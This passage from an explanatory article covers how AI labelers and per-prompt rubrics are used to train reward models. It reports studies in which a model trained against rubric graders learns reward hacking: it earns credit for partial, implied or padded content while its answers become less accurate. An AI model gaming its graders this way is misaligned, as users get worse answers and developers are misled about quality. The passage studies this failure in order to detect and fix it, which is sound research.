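In a test of the first round, filtering new data with AI labelers alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Filtering it with human labels raised the score by 2.3 points. Showing the AI labelers similar human-labeled cases raised the score by 0.9 points compared with AI labeling without those cases. The human labelers could consult search engines and AI models, so the test doesn't show how unaided people compare with AI labelers. Newer AI labelers might do better than the ones tested. Still, the test suggests that a few well-chosen human judgments can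 improve a large number of AI labels.

*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on legal questions. Annotators with legal training wrote the rubrics. A model scored answers to questions whose results couldn't be checked mechanically, and a person verified each comparison. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, people agreed with the automatic labels about 80% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another.

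The team kept only comparisons on which the person and the automatic score agreed. That makes the labels more reliable, but it also discards the cases a developer would most want to see, those where the model may have misread the rubric.

### A separate rubric for every prompt

OpenAI's rule-based rewards applied a fixed set of statements to many prompts. More recent projects give each prompt its own rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and an AI grader marks each one as met or not. When every criterion has a positive weight, the reward is

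R = weight of the criteria met / total weight

Suppose a user asks what to do about a sprained ankle, and the rubric gives 3 points for mentioning rest, 3 for ice, and 4 for advising a doctor's visit if the ankle can't bear weight. A short answer that covers all three points gets 10 out of 10, and so does a two-page answer that covers them but also claims that running speeds up healing.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap much like this one. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions and separated two possible faults, graders that misapply the rubric and rubrics that leave something out.

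To detect the first fault, they compared the grader used in training with a panel of three stronger models. They measured the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training grader that the whole panel rejected. With a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both graders gave credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) identifies a similar fault, "vacuous credit", in which a grader rewards empty assurances or generic safety advice in place of the required content.

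A stronger grader didn't fix the second fault. After the model was trained on medical questions with that grader, the panel of three judges preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. They rated the trained model about 1 point higher for completeness on a 7-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for accuracy and 2.9 points lower for conciseness.

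The rubrics help explain why. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% depended on whether its claims were true or whether it avoided a fault. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues call the weighting a plausible explanation, because they didn't retrain the model with rebalanced rubrics. Each configuration also had only one training run. Judges without a rubric aren't neutral, since they use their own idea of a good answer, which may undervalue detail.

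*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This makes a rubric harder to game, but it can't add a penalty for false claims to a rubric that lacks one. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair rubrics before training begins. That is the better time to add a missing criterion, provided the repair process detects that it is missing.

### When every label repeats the same mistake

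Speed is the clearest advantage of an AI labeler. In the earlier emoji example, old labels outweighed a new rule. An AI labeler could replace all the old labels with ones that follow the rule, perhaps overnight. OpenAI's researchers could have done the same with their outdated safety labels.

An AI labeler doesn't get tired, skip the end of a long manual or miss later clarifications. When it has understood a rule correctly, it will usually apply that rule more consistently than a group of hurried contractors.

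An AI labeler's consistency becomes a problem when it misunderstands a rule. Suppose three of ten human labelers think that a rule against "unnecessary warnings" forbids allergy warnings in recipes. If everyone labels the same number of comparisons and follows their own reading, the recipe with the warning still wins 70% of the time, and training favours it. If a single AI labeler does all the labeling and makes the same mistake, the warning loses every time. An audit would also notice the disagreement among the ten people, but it would find none in the AI labeler's work.

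Using several AI labelers helps only if they make different mistakes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides an AI grader's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging graders, like averaging reward models, does not remove any bias they share. The two rubric graders made similar errors, and GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek ranked principles similarly, which suggests that models from different developers can judge in much the same way. But the judges in the stress test disagreed about the Model Spec often enough to reveal many unclear passages, so a mixed panel is still better than one model at finding such passages.

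A more independent check is for the people who wrote the rules to label a random sample themselves, without seeing the AI's answers. If a misreading affects 1 comparison in 100, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. For rarer cases, such as allergy warnings in a general chatbot's data, searching for the relevant comparisons works better than random sampling.
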